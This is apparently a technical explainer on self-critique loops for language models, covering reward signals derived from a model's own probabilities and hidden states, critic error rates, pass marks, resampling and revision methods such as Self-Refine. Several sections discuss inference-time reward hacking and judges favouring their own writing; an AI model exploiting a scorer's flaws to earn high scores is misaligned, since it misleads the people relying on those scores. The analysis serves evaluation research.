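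The cause is how training changes token probabilities. Suppose the preferred response is "Yes" and a paraphrase of it is "Sure". Training raises the probability of "Yes", and because the probabilities of all tokens add up to 1, other tokens must lose probability. The most likely alternatives, including "Sure", tend to lose the most. Similarly, lowering the probability of a rejected "No" can raise that of "Nope". An explicit reward model avoids this because its score depends on the internal representation, which tends to be similar for responses with similar meanings.

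With realistic data, the gap was smaller but still clear. After training on general chat, explicit models ranked new responses correctly 75.2% of the time and implicit ones 64.6%. On reworded or translated responses, the figures were 66.5% and 60.2%. After training on one set of mathematics problems, explicit models scored 98.8% on another set and implicit ones 51.5%.

Implicit rewards aren't always worse. When the models trained on chat judged mathematics and code, the implicit ones scored 72.0%, compared with 62.1% for the others. Liu and colleagues also found that DPO models did better on RM-Bench than comparable models trained as classifiers. Both results fit Razin and colleagues' explanation, which is about changes of wording and doesn't imply that implicit rewards do worse on new subjects.

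Implicit models can learn to judge responses without learning to write them, so having to do both does not seem to explain their shortcomings. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit models judged 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly but could not produce a single valid route.

This is a serious weakness for a revision loop, because many revisions mostly change the wording, and the score could change while the advice stays the same. The probability of "Yes" seems safer. Razin and colleagues report that their main conclusions about explicit reward models also hold for scorers that use this probability. They tested models with at most 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may be less sensitive to wording.

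### The endogenous reward

The implicit reward requires preference data. Li and colleagues argue that any model trained to predict text already contains a reward, which they call endogenous. They derive it through inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring from someone's behaviour the reward that would explain their choices. Here the behaviour is writing, and each choice is a token.

Let $s_h$ be the question plus the draft up to position $h$, let $a_h$ be the token written there, and let $f(s,a)$ be the model's logit, or raw score, for token $a$.

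1. Imagine a writer who chooses tokens for their long-run value $Q(s,a)$, which counts the reward for this token and for everything a good continuation would bring. The writer also values some variety. The best strategy is then to pick each token with probability $e^{Q(s,a)} / \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}$.
2. To infer $Q$ from a body of text, find the values that make the text most probable under this formula. Next-token training already does so, because it finds the logits that make the text most probable under the same formula. The logits are therefore a valid solution for $Q$.
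3. The value of being at a position, including the bonus for variety, is the average of $Q(s,a) - \log \pi(a\mid s)$. With the probabilities from step 1, that difference is the same for every token: $V(s) = \log \sum_{a'} e^{f(s,a')}$. This is the log-sum-exp of the logits.
4. Long-run value is the reward now plus the value of the next position, so $f(s_h,a_h) = r(s_h,a_h) + V(s_{h+1})$. Rearranging gives

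$$r(s_h,a_h) = f(s_h,a_h) - \log\sum_{a'} e^{f(s_{h+1},a')}$$

A token's reward is its logit minus the log-sum-exp at the next position. To score a whole draft, note that $f(s_h,a_h) = \log\pi(a_h\mid s_h) + V(s_h)$. When the loop adds up the rewards, each position's value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and nearly everything cancels. If the value after the last token is zero, what remains is

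$$\sum_{h} r(s_h,a_h) = \log \pi(y\mid x) + V(s_1)$$

The last term depends only on the question, so when two drafts answer the same question, the endogenous reward is higher for the one the model was more likely to write. In the table above, it ranks "Yes you can" higher (−1.31 to −2.41), whereas the implicit reward ranks it lower.

The derivation assumes that the people who wrote the training text were close to optimal at whatever the reward measures, but much of that text comes from people who were joking, selling something or repeating a mistake. If most forum posts say ibuprofen is fine with blood pressure tablets, the model will assign that answer a higher probability, and the endogenous reward for it will be higher. In *LC-ERD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call this mimetic bias, since the reward measures statistical likelihood and not whether the reasoning is sound. Li and colleagues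 also warn that training on the reward could amplify a model's existing biases.

Their guarantee about the reward's accuracy is also weaker than it looks. The inferred preference between two responses can differ from the true one by at most $H\varepsilon/2$, where $H$ is the length in tokens and $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap in log-probability between the model and the ideal writer at any token. For a response of 100 tokens, an error of about 2% in the model's probability for a single token is enough to raise this limit to 1, where it rules nothing out.

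The reward does depend on instructions. With a system prompt about academic writing, it matched 76.9% of preferences in an academic test set but only 52.6% in one about entertainment. Designers could put their standard in the system prompt and score each draft with that prompt in place. Subtracting the draft's log-probability under a neutral prompt would probably remove much of the effect of ordinary fluency on the score, as the reference model does in the implicit reward.

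### A small scorer on hidden states

For every token, each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Hidden states contain more information than the model's output text. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) averaged the hidden states over each attempt at a mathematics problem and found that a simple linear classifier could tell right attempts from wrong ones about 80% of the time.

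Their scorer, SWIFT, works token by token. It joins the hidden states from all layers into one vector $h_t$, and a single linear step turns that vector into a reward $r_t$ and a raw gate $\tilde g_t$. The gate decides how much the token counts:

$$g_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\tilde g_t}}, \qquad R = \frac{\sum_t g_t\, r_t}{\sum_t g_t}$$

For example, if one token has a gate of 0.9 and a reward of −2, and another has a gate of 0.1 and a reward of 1, the total is −1.7. The scorer can therefore let one bad step outweigh a page of harmless text.

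For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SWIFT has about 270,000 parameters, compared with 7 to 13 billion for the reward models it was tested against. It was trained on 6,000 questions per dataset, with eight attempts at each. The test used best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes several answers and the scorer picks one. On the MATH dataset, the Llama model got 47.2% right with one attempt and 62.6% when SWIFT picked from 64. The best competing reward model reached 53.4%. Guo and colleagues retrained one reward model on the same kind of data, which makes the comparison with it fairer. Averaged over all the MATH settings, SWIFT scored 57.5% and the retrained model 51.1%. On easier school mathematics, the difference was small, at 89.0% to 88.4%.

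SWIFT is only partly internal, because its signal comes from the model's own activations but its scorer learned from answer keys. For the ibuprofen assistant, the designers would need people to label a good number of drafts against the standard before the loop ran. The experiments also don't show that hidden states reveal a needless refusal or a missing warning as clearly as they reveal a wrong sum. The method needs access to the model's internals, though Guo and colleagues report a version that uses only logits and works with some closed models.

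Such scorers can also seem better than they are when tested on a mix of easy and hard questions. Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, trained a classifier on the hidden states of Huginn-3.5B, a model that reasons without writing out its steps. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored close to 1.0 on school mathematics and about 0.8 on Python programs. Part of that performance may come from recognising easy problems. This can't explain SWIFT's gains, because SWIFT chose between answers to the same question. In a loop with a fixed pass mark, a scorer that recognised only difficulty would accept any draft on an easy question and reject every draft on a hard one.

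### Alignment or typicality?

RM-Bench offers a way to check whether a score responds to substance or to style. Liu and colleagues prepared each response in a short version, a detailed one, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting. In the "Easy" comparisons the better response is also the longer or more heavily formatted one, and in the "Hard" comparisons the worse response is. As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) points out, a scorer that relies on length or formatting does well on Easy and badly on Hard. Li and colleagues' figures, in per cent correct, are:

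| Score | Easy | Same style | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 86.9 | 74.4 | 49.4 |
| Probability of "Yes" | 70.7 | 65.3 | 57.8 |
| Prompted comparison of two responses | 70.3 | 62.3 | 51.7 |
| Skywork, a trained reward model | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |

The endogenous reward has the highest average of the four, at 70.2%, just ahead of Skywork. But it drops by 37.5 points from Easy to Hard, where it does no better than guessing. The probability of "Yes" drops by only 12.9 points and is the best of the four on Hard. Skywork drops even more than the endogenous reward, so sensitivity to style isn't unique to internal rewards.

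The endogenous reward's good result on Easy is also odd, because a sum of log-probabilities falls with every token and so should favour short responses and do badly there. The explanation is probably that Li and colleagues didn't test the plain sum. They gave the first token full weight and reduced the weight by 7% with each later token, down to a floor of 3%. In a 400-token response, the first 49 tokens then carry more than half the weight. With unequal weights, the values of successive positions no longer cancel, so the derivation doesn't directly justify the score they tested.

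The type of error matters too. The endogenous reward was right on 84.7% of chat pairs but only 56.7% of mathematics pairs and 53.2% of code pairs. To make the bad chat responses, Liu and colleagues had a model insert factual errors into good answers, which may leave text that reads slightly wrong. The bad solutions in mathematics and code were mistakes GPT-4o made on its own. A reward that measured how typical a response is would produce this pattern. But Skywork also did poorly on mathematics and code, at 60.6% and 54.5%, so those pairs may just be harder.

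Prompted verdicts have this problem too. Perplexity measures how surprising a model finds a text, and *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that nearly all the judges it tested gave higher marks to less surprising responses, whoever had written them. It suggested that models favour their own writing because it is familiar. Later work suggests that familiarity is only part of the explanation. In comparisons of Chinese and English answers, *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference, which would account for at most a sixth of the variation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that even among the least surprising quarter of responses, judges still favoured their own, clearly on programming tasks but barely on health questions.

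Some apparent self-preference may also be error. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that a judge that can't solve a problem will misjudge anyone's answer to it, so only the extra credit it gives its own wrong answers should count as bias. The distinction matters less to someone running a loop, because both causes let bad drafts pass. Every draft in a self-critique loop is the critic's own work, so a general bias towards its own writing would raise all the scores together and make the pass mark too easy to reach. A preference for typical wording does more damage because it can also rank a worse draft above a better one.

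On this evidence, the probability the model assigns to "Yes" in answer to a narrow question is probably the best default reward for an alignment standard. The question states the standard directly, and this method was the most reliable when style was misleading.

| Source of the reward | Formula | Cost per draft | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted verdict or number | The printed score, or the average over swapped labels | One call, or two with a swap | Text only | Ties and position bias |
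| Probability of "Yes", or repeated votes | $\pi(\text{Yes})/[\pi(\text{Yes})+\pi(\text{No})]$, or the share of "Yes" votes | One short call, or one per vote | Token probabilities, or text only for votes | Repeats the critic's usual mistakes |
| Stated confidence | The stated figure $c$ | A few tokens | Text only | Overconfidence |
| Implicit reward | $\lambda\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ | One pass through each of two models | Probabilities from both models | Reacts to wording; not comparable across questions |
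| Endogenous reward | $\log\pi(y\mid x)+V(s_1)$ | Almost nothing if the loop keeps the logits | Logits | Rewards typical text; not comparable across questions |
| Scorer on hidden states (SWIFT) | $\sum_t g_t r_t/\sum_t g_t$ | Very little, after one round of training | Hidden states, or logits in one version | Needs labelled drafts; tested on correctness, not alignment |

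## Measuring the critic and setting the pass mark

Once the designers set a pass mark, every score becomes a yes or a no, and the critic can make two kinds of mistake. The false acceptance rate, $\rho_0$, is the probability that it passes a draft that fails the standard. The false rejection rate, $\rho_1$, is the probability that it rejects a draft that meets the standard. Together they give the critic's discrimination, which statisticians know as Youden's J:

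$$J = 1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1$$

A perfect critic has a J of 1. A critic with a J of 0 passes good and bad drafts at the same rate, so its verdicts carry no information about quality.

### Estimating the error rates

To estimate these rates, the designers need drafts that people have labelled. They collect a few hundred drafts before the critic has filtered any, ask careful people to mark each one good or bad without seeing the critic's score, and run the critic on all of them. As *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains, each rate comes from its own group of drafts, either those marked good or those marked bad.

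Suppose people label 300 ibuprofen drafts and find 200 good and 100 bad. The critic passes 30 of the bad drafts and rejects 20 of the good ones, so $\rho_0$ is 0.3, $\rho_1$ is 0.1 and J is 0.6. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.21 to 0.39 for $\rho_0$, 0.06 to 0.14 for $\rho_1$ and 0.50 to 0.70 for J. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends publishing all three with their intervals.

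The interval for $\rho_0$ depends only on the number of bad drafts. With 15 bad drafts among the 300, it would run from about 0.07 to 0.53. Designers whose model usually writes good drafts should therefore label extra drafts from questions it often answers badly. Spoiling good drafts on purpose is quicker, but would probably make the critic look better than it is.

A simpler statistic, the percentage of drafts on which the critic and people agree, can be misleading. If 95% of the drafts are good, a critic that passes everything agrees with people 95% of the time, although its J is 0. The critic in the example would agree only 89% of the time. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends J because the proportion of good drafts in the sample doesn't affect either error rate.

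The rates at which a judge accepts right and wrong answers can still vary with the difficulty of the question. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that both rates did so for eight language-model judges on graduate-level science questions. Applying the average rates to every question made extra judge calls look at least twice as useful as they were.

Iyengar also measured how much a mix of easy and hard questions can make a scorer look better than it is. On a set of software problems, a correct fix outscored an incorrect one with probability 0.79 when the two fixes could come from different problems, and 0.75 when they came from the same problem. A loop chooses among drafts for one question, so 0.75 is the relevant figure. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) reports discrimination separately for problems that a small model solves less than a fifth of the time, and it would be sensible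 to do the same for unusual drug combinations.

The critic's pass rates need to be measured again when the model changes. Iyengar compared wrong mathematics answers from a large Llama model and a small one, using 19 reward models as critics. At a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 critics passed the large model's wrong answers more often than the small model's. When the pass mark was reset for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did. In a self-critique loop, an upgrade usually replaces both the writer and the critic, and either change may make the old rates wrong.

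### What resampling delivers

Let $g$ be the share of drafts that meet the standard before the critic acts. A fresh draft is good and passes with probability $g(1-\rho_1)$. It is bad and passes with probability $(1-g)\rho_0$. If the loop keeps drawing fresh drafts until one passes, the share of accepted drafts that are good is

$$\frac{g(1-\rho_1)}{g(1-\rho_1)+(1-g)\rho_0}$$

The denominator is the probability that a single draft passes, so the expected number of draws is 1 divided by it. With $\rho_0 = 0.3$ and $\rho_1 = 0.1$:

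| Share of good drafts, $g$ | Good and passes | Bad and passes | Accepted drafts that are good | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 92% | 1.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 43% | 2.4 |

A critic with a fixed pass mark is fairly reliable on the easy question but wrong more often than right on the hard one.

Critics with the same J can give different results. A stricter critic with $\rho_0 = 0.05$ and $\rho_1 = 0.35$ also has a J of 0.6, but on the hard question 76% of the drafts it accepts are good, and it takes 5.9 draws on average to accept one. For a given question, the share of accepted drafts that are good depends on the ratio $(1-\rho_1)/\rho_0$, which is how many times more likely a good draft is to pass than a bad one. This ratio is 3 for the original critic and 13 for the stricter one.

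More retries do not change the share of accepted drafts that are good. The loop generates and scores each draft independently, so on a given question a draft that passes on the tenth attempt is as likely to be good as one that passes on the first. Retries do make the loop return an answer more often. On the hard question, one attempt gives an accepted good draft 18% of the time, an accepted bad one 24%, and the fallback 58%. With ten attempts, those figures are 43%, 57% and less than 1%. If the fallback was a referral to a pharmacist, the extra attempts replace nearly all the referrals with answers that are more often bad than good.

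The damage is greatest when good drafts are rare. If only 2% of drafts are good, the chance of returning a bad one rises from 29% with one attempt to 92% with ten. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) describes a similar problem when the loop draws a batch and keeps the highest-scoring draft. If the number of good drafts in the batch stays the same, adding bad ones can only raise the chance that a bad draft scores highest and passes.

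The pass rate by itself is a poor measure of quality. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) write it as $\rho_0 + Jg$ in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, so a loop in which no draft is good still has a pass rate of $\rho_0$. Designers who know the error rates can calculate $g$ from the pass rate. With the rates above, a pass rate of 60% means that $g$ is 0.5. But if $J$ were only 0.05, an error of one percentage point in the pass rate would shift the estimate of $g$ by 20 points.

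All of this assumes independent drafts. Revision can repair a bad draft or damage a good one, so $g$ changes from round to round.

### Asking the critic more than once

One way to lower the false acceptance rate is to run the critic three times on each draft and accept only drafts that pass every time. If the three verdicts are independent, a good draft passes with probability $0.9^3 = 0.729$ and a bad one with probability $0.3^3 = 0.027$. On the hard question, the share of accepted drafts that are good rises from 43% to 87%, and the average number of draws rises to about 6. The loop can stop checking a draft at the first rejection, so it makes about 10 critic calls per accepted draft, compared with 2.4 when the critic runs once per draft.

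Accepting a draft that passes two votes out of three is much less effective, giving only 53%. Wu and colleagues use Bayes' rule to turn a vote count into the probability that a draft is good. On the hard question, two passes and one rejection raise that probability only from 20% to 24%.

The votes may not be independent, though, because a critic that never learned about the kidney risk will probably keep missing it. If the votes are fully correlated, the second and third repeat the first, and the share stays at 43%.

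The designers can use the labelled drafts to test how correlated the critic's votes are. They run the critic three times on each of the 100 bad drafts and count how many pass every time. About 3 should pass if the votes are independent, and about 30 if they are fully correlated. Suppose 15 bad drafts pass all three votes, along with 80% of the good drafts. Then 57% of the accepted drafts on the hard question would be good.

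Even different models share mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of 11,015 wrong mathematics answers passed at least six of the eight judges. The judges accepted about half of the wrong answers on average, so only about 15% would have passed that many judges if the errors had been independent. Iyengar then treated a call to a randomly chosen judge as one vote. Going from one vote to a majority of nine raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also that of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On the science questions, nine votes reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and the share of questions answered correctly rose by 4.8 percentage points with 64 drafts. Votes from one model under one prompt are probably more correlated than these.

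Averaging graded scores has the same limit. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that averaging more reward models removes their independent errors but leaves any error they share.

### Late acceptances

An auditor can learn nothing about an accepted draft from the number of attempts within a single question, but can learn a good deal from it across many questions, because the easy questions tend to pass early, leaving the hard ones for later attempts.

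Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this with two programming benchmarks, each with a short set of tests and a much more thorough one. The short set served as the critic, and the thorough set determined which programs were really correct. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+ and at least 50 on the other benchmark.

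They also modelled tasks as either easy or hard. For the small model Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks were easy. It solved the easy tasks 87% of the time and the hard ones 13%. The tests passed every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. At those rates, one rejection raises the probability that the task is hard from 42% to 83%. A program that passes on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time, one that passes on the second 58%, and one that passes on the third 42%. A loop should therefore record the round in which each answer passed.

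Stroebl and colleagues then gave a correct program 1 point, gave nothing when no program passed, and deducted up to 8 points for an incorrect program that passed. With a 4-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they highlighted, even if computing was free. In their theoretical model, with a 10-point penalty, the best limit for almost every language model was zero attempts.

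Resampling also could not make up for a weak model. Even with unlimited retries, many of the weaker models would be less accurate than GPT-4o was on its first attempt, because too many of their passing programs were wrong. Iyengar found, on the same benchmark, that the short tests passed only 1.5% of wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B but 31% of GPT-4o's. A weak model's passing programs can still be wrong more often, because it writes many more wrong programs to begin with. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%. About 12% of the weak model's passing programs would then be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong one's.

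### Graded scores and extreme errors

A graded score lets the designers be stricter without asking for more votes. Suppose the score is true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A draft that scores 2 then has an expected quality of 1, because quality and error have the same distribution and so each contributes half of the score on average.

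The highest score in a batch therefore overestimates quality, an effect known as the winner's curse. In this model, the best-scoring draft of 10 has an average score of 2.2 and an average quality of 1.1. For the best of 100, the averages are 3.5 and 1.8. Choosing from more drafts still improves the quality of the selected draft, but it also widens the gap between score and quality.

That may fail if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. A very high score is then more likely to come from a huge error than from unusually high quality. Suppose one draft in a thousand contains some wording that adds 10 points to its score and has nothing to do with its quality:

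| Pass mark | Average quality of accepted drafts, normal error | With one freak score per thousand drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.66 |
| 4 | 2.21 | 1.55 |
| 5 | 2.68 | 0.45 |

About 1% of accepted drafts are freaks at a pass mark of 2, but 83% are at a pass mark of 5, because few ordinary drafts score that high. This mixture resembles a heavy-tailed distribution only over the range in the table. If the error is truly heavy-tailed and quality is normally distributed, the average quality of accepted drafts eventually falls back to that of an unfiltered draft as the pass mark rises. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a similar result for training. When the error is heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than before.

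A score from 0 to 10 is bounded, but the same problem can appear at the top of the scale if drafts scoring 10 are worse than those scoring 9.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly general conditions, average true quality changes direction at most once as best-of-N sampling draws more drafts. When quality rises and then falls, there is a best number of drafts, and drawing more lowers average quality.

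Their method, HedgeTune, finds that number from drafts that have both a score and a measure of true quality. It ranks the drafts by score and estimates the average quality $q(u)$ at each percentile $u$, from 0 to 1. The top scorer among $N$ drafts lands at percentile $u$ with density $Nu^{N-1}$, so its expected quality is

$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

HedgeTune picks the $N$ that makes this largest. For example, if a draft's quality equals its score percentile, except that the top 5% of drafts are worthless, then a single draft has an average quality of 0.45, the highest-scoring of 4 averages 0.62, and the highest-scoring of 50 averages 0.07.

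They also tuned a softer version of best-of-N, which chooses among the drafts at random but favours higher scores. In one experiment, they drew 60,000 responses to a single prompt and deliberately made the score misleading for the top ones. When this affected the top 5%, the tuned version achieved about 10% higher true reward than ordinary best-of-N once there were around 50 drafts. A more realistic experiment used 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. Small reward models learned from the preferences of a larger one, which stood in for true quality. In some runs, true quality rose and then fell, and tuning kept it near the peak. In others, the small model's scores were misleading from the start, and it was best not to select at all.

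HedgeTune still needs an outside judge to measure true quality. The experiments used a reward model as a stand-in for true quality, and the language models were small, so the results are weak evidence of where the peak would fall for a current assistant.

### Why a small trial can mislead

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, worked out how far a stricter pass mark can help. They used the ROC curve, which plots the share of good drafts that pass against the share of bad drafts that pass as the pass mark moves. At the strict end, where almost nothing passes, the slope $m$ of the curve is how many times more likely a good draft is than a bad one to get the very highest scores. As the pass mark rises, the share of accepted drafts that are good approaches

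$$\frac{mg}{mg + 1 - g}$$

If $g$ is 0.2, the limit is 43% when $m$ is 3 and 83% when $m$ is 20. Best-of-N approaches the same limit as $N$ grows. If a higher score consistently means a draft is more likely to be good, resampling until one passes is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of drafts. Best-of-N also never becomes less accurate as $N$ grows in that case, so the decline that Khalaf and colleagues found can only occur if, over some range of scores, a higher score means a draft is less likely to be good.

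Testing a critic at a lenient pass mark gives almost no information about how it performs at a strict one. Two critics can therefore perform equally well in a trial with few drafts and very differently with more. Dorner and colleagues tested this on school mathematics questions, with small Qwen and Llama models writing answers and various models scoring them from 0 to 10. When they drew 1,000 answers to a single question, the formulas predicted accuracy closely. On one question, best-of-N gave almost the same accuracy with every critic up to three drafts, but accuracy differed between critics beyond that. Across the whole test set, critics with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters also performed the same at first and differed only when the loop drew more answers. Designers who plan to use a strict pass mark should test the critic at that pass mark.

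### Choosing the pass mark

The right pass mark depends on how much harm each of the two errors does. Suppose the fallback, here a referral to a pharmacist, has a value of 0, a good answer has a value of 1, and a bad answer has a value of $-c$. Returning an accepted draft is then better than the fallback only when more than $c/(1+c)$ of accepted drafts are good. With $c = 4$, that is 80%. The risk of missing a kidney warning could justify a much higher figure.

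A false rejection usually costs less, because the loop can draw again. Suppose the labelled drafts give these invented rates for three pass marks:

| Pass mark | $\rho_0$ | $\rho_1$ | J | Accepted drafts that are good, and draws, at $g = 0.8$ | The same at $g = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 92%, 1.3 draws | 43%, 2.4 draws |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 96%, 1.7 draws | 59%, 4.2 draws |
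| 9 | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 97%, 3.5 draws | 69%, 9.8 draws |

On the easy question, with a penalty of 0.05 per draw, the loop's average value is 0.55 at a pass mark of 7, 0.71 at 8 and 0.69 at 9, so 8 is the best choice even though 7 has the highest J. On the hard question, none of the pass marks reaches 80%, so the assistant should refer the person to a pharmacist. Three unanimous votes at a pass mark of 7 would reach 87% if the votes were independent, but the designers would have to check their independence first.

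A strict pass mark makes less sense when the loop can't try again. On Iyengar's software problems, with one attempt per problem, a pass mark of 0.5 cut the share solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the critic rejected correct fixes and there was nothing to replace them. The best plan was to use no critic with one attempt, a lenient pass mark with two, and a stricter one with four or more. That calculation treated a wrong fix as no worse than no fix. For a medical answer, it might still be better to reject a doubtful first draft and send the person to a pharmacist.

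If the designers can't agree on how serious each kind of error is, they can instead choose a false acceptance rate they will tolerate. *Give Up to Get More* sets its pass marks so that a chosen share of the wrong answers in a calibration set would pass, then measures the error rates on other problems. It needs other problems because a pass mark tends to look better on the drafts used to choose it. A few hundred labels may be too few for a very strict target. Even if none of 100 bad drafts passes, the true false acceptance rate could be as high as 3%. On a question where one draft in 20 is good and the critic passes half of the good ones, only 47% of accepted drafts would be good at that rate.

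## Ways to regenerate a rejected draft

After rejecting a draft, a loop can start again, rewrite the draft, or regenerate it from the point where it went wrong. Suppose a 100-token draft about ibuprofen goes wrong at token 61, where it says that any blood pressure tablet is safe to take with ibuprofen. The compute figures below are invented and leave out scoring, which all three methods need.

| Method | What it carries forward | Tokens to write | Main risk |
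|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Nothing | 100 | The model makes the same mistake again |
| Revision | The whole draft and a critique | 140, if the critique takes 40 | The new draft copies the mistake or spoils something that was right |
| Rewinding | The first 60 tokens | 40 | The mistake follows from something in the part it kept |

Resampling needs only a score, while revision needs a written critique and requires the model to reread the old draft. Rewinding generates the least text but requires locating the mistake, which can take many extra calls to the critic. It also depends on the opening being sound. If the draft began with "Yes, that's fine", rewinding to token 61 would keep those words, and they would still influence the rest.

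### Self-Refine

The best-known revision loop is Self-Refine, from 2023. One model does everything, under three prompts:

1. It writes a draft.
2. It writes feedback on the draft. The prompt includes examples of feedback that names a particular fault and a particular change.
3. It rewrites the draft using the feedback. The prompt also contains the earlier drafts and feedback, to discourage the model from repeating old mistakes.

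The loop repeats the feedback and revision steps until it reaches a fixed limit or the feedback calls for no more changes. For example, the draft email "Send me the data ASAP" might be criticized as impolite, and the next version would ask the colleague to send the data at her earliest convenience.

"Self-Refine: Iterative Refinement with Self-Feedback" reports an average gain of about 20 percentage points over a single draft, across seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. The gains varied a lot by task. With GPT-4, the score for dialogue rose from 25.4 to 74.6, but the score for school mathematics rose only from 92.9 to 93.1.

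Those two results also measure different things. The mathematics figures are the share of problems solved, while the dialogue figures are the share of direct comparisons each version won. A judge preferred the revised reply 74.6% of the time, but a small, consistent improvement could produce a number that large. People compared some of the outputs blind and GPT-4 stood in for them on the rest, so in the GPT-4 experiments the same model wrote, criticised, revised and judged the outputs.

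### Critiques that the writer can use

A correct critique can still fail to help if it doesn't say what to change. A small model is probably more likely to fix a draft when told "Add that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys when someone takes it with both a water tablet and a -pril or -sartan medicine" than when told "The draft overlooks interactions with drugs that act on the renin–angiotensin system."

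Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, compared the effects of larger critics and larger revisers on a writing benchmark. They kept the draft and the reviser the same and replaced a small critic with larger ones. A judge rated the larger critics' comments more highly, but on average the revisions followed them hardly any better and improved little more. When they instead gave the same critique to a larger reviser, the revisions followed it more closely and improved more.

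They then trained a critic for one particular reviser. Both started as Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. For each draft, the critic writes four critiques, and the reviser rewrites the draft once under each. A larger judge model reads the request, draft, critique and revision together and gives a score $r_i$ from 1 to 10. The score depends on whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the revision acts on it, whether that aspect improves, and whether everything still fits the request. Training then favours critiques that beat the average of their group:

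$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the four scores. Scores of 8, 6, 5 and 5 give values of 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82, so training makes the first critique more likely and the last two less likely. All four critiques concern the same draft and go to the same reviser, so an easy request can't make one of them look better than the others.

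To see how much the feedback itself contributed, Kim and colleagues gave the reviser several kinds of feedback on the same drafts, which scored 72.33 before revision:

| Feedback | Score after revision |
|---|---|
| None, only a prompt to revise | 73.30 |
| Generic advice | 73.34 |
| A critique written for a different draft | 72.88 |
| Critique from an untrained critic with 120 billion parameters | 73.82 |
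| Critic trained only on how good its critiques look | 74.23 |
| Critic trained only on how much the revision improves | 74.44 |
| Critic trained on the combined score | 75.11 |

About a third of the best critic's gain was available without any critique, so tests of a revision loop should include a no-critique control. The rest came from feedback on the specific draft. The small trained critic beat one 15 times its size.

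The reviser can also learn from its own successful revisions, but its weaknesses then change, so the critic needs more training. Kim and colleagues alternated the two kinds of training for three rounds. The score for the reviser's first drafts rose to 76.72, compared with 75.96 when they trained the critic once and then the reviser. In blind comparisons on 50 prompts, human raters preferred the alternating version on 36 and the other on 5. Two critics tailored to other small models helped less, with final scores of 74.62 and 75.08.

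The training signal came from a much larger model, so this isn't pure self-critique. Claude Opus 4.8, a second judge from another developer, picked the same best critique as the first judge for 89.5% of the prompts checked, so the critic probably didn't just learn one judge's quirks. But the tests covered creative writing and research reports, and a critic for the ibuprofen assistant would also have to get the medical facts right.

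### Revision or fresh drafts at equal cost?

Three rounds of Self-Refine take seven calls to the model, and a loop could spend the same tokens on independent attempts. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, compared the two on 150 school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and 150 competition problems (MATH-500), using small Qwen2.5 models. The independent attempts were put to a vote, with the most common answer winning. The figures are percentages correct:

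| Model and test | One attempt | Self-Refine | Voting, same tokens as Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0 | 72.0 | 78.3 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 53.6 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3 | 83.3 | 88.1 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 63.7 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.3 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 |

Self-Refine used roughly five to six times as many tokens as a single attempt, and its accuracy was exactly the same in five of the six settings. In those five, its revisions either left the answers unchanged or broke as many as they fixed. Voting was more accurate than Self-Refine in all six settings, and that consistency is more persuasive than any single gap. Three of the six gaps were statistically significant after correcting for the number of methods tested in each setting, but none would be under a stricter correction for all 36 comparisons in the study.

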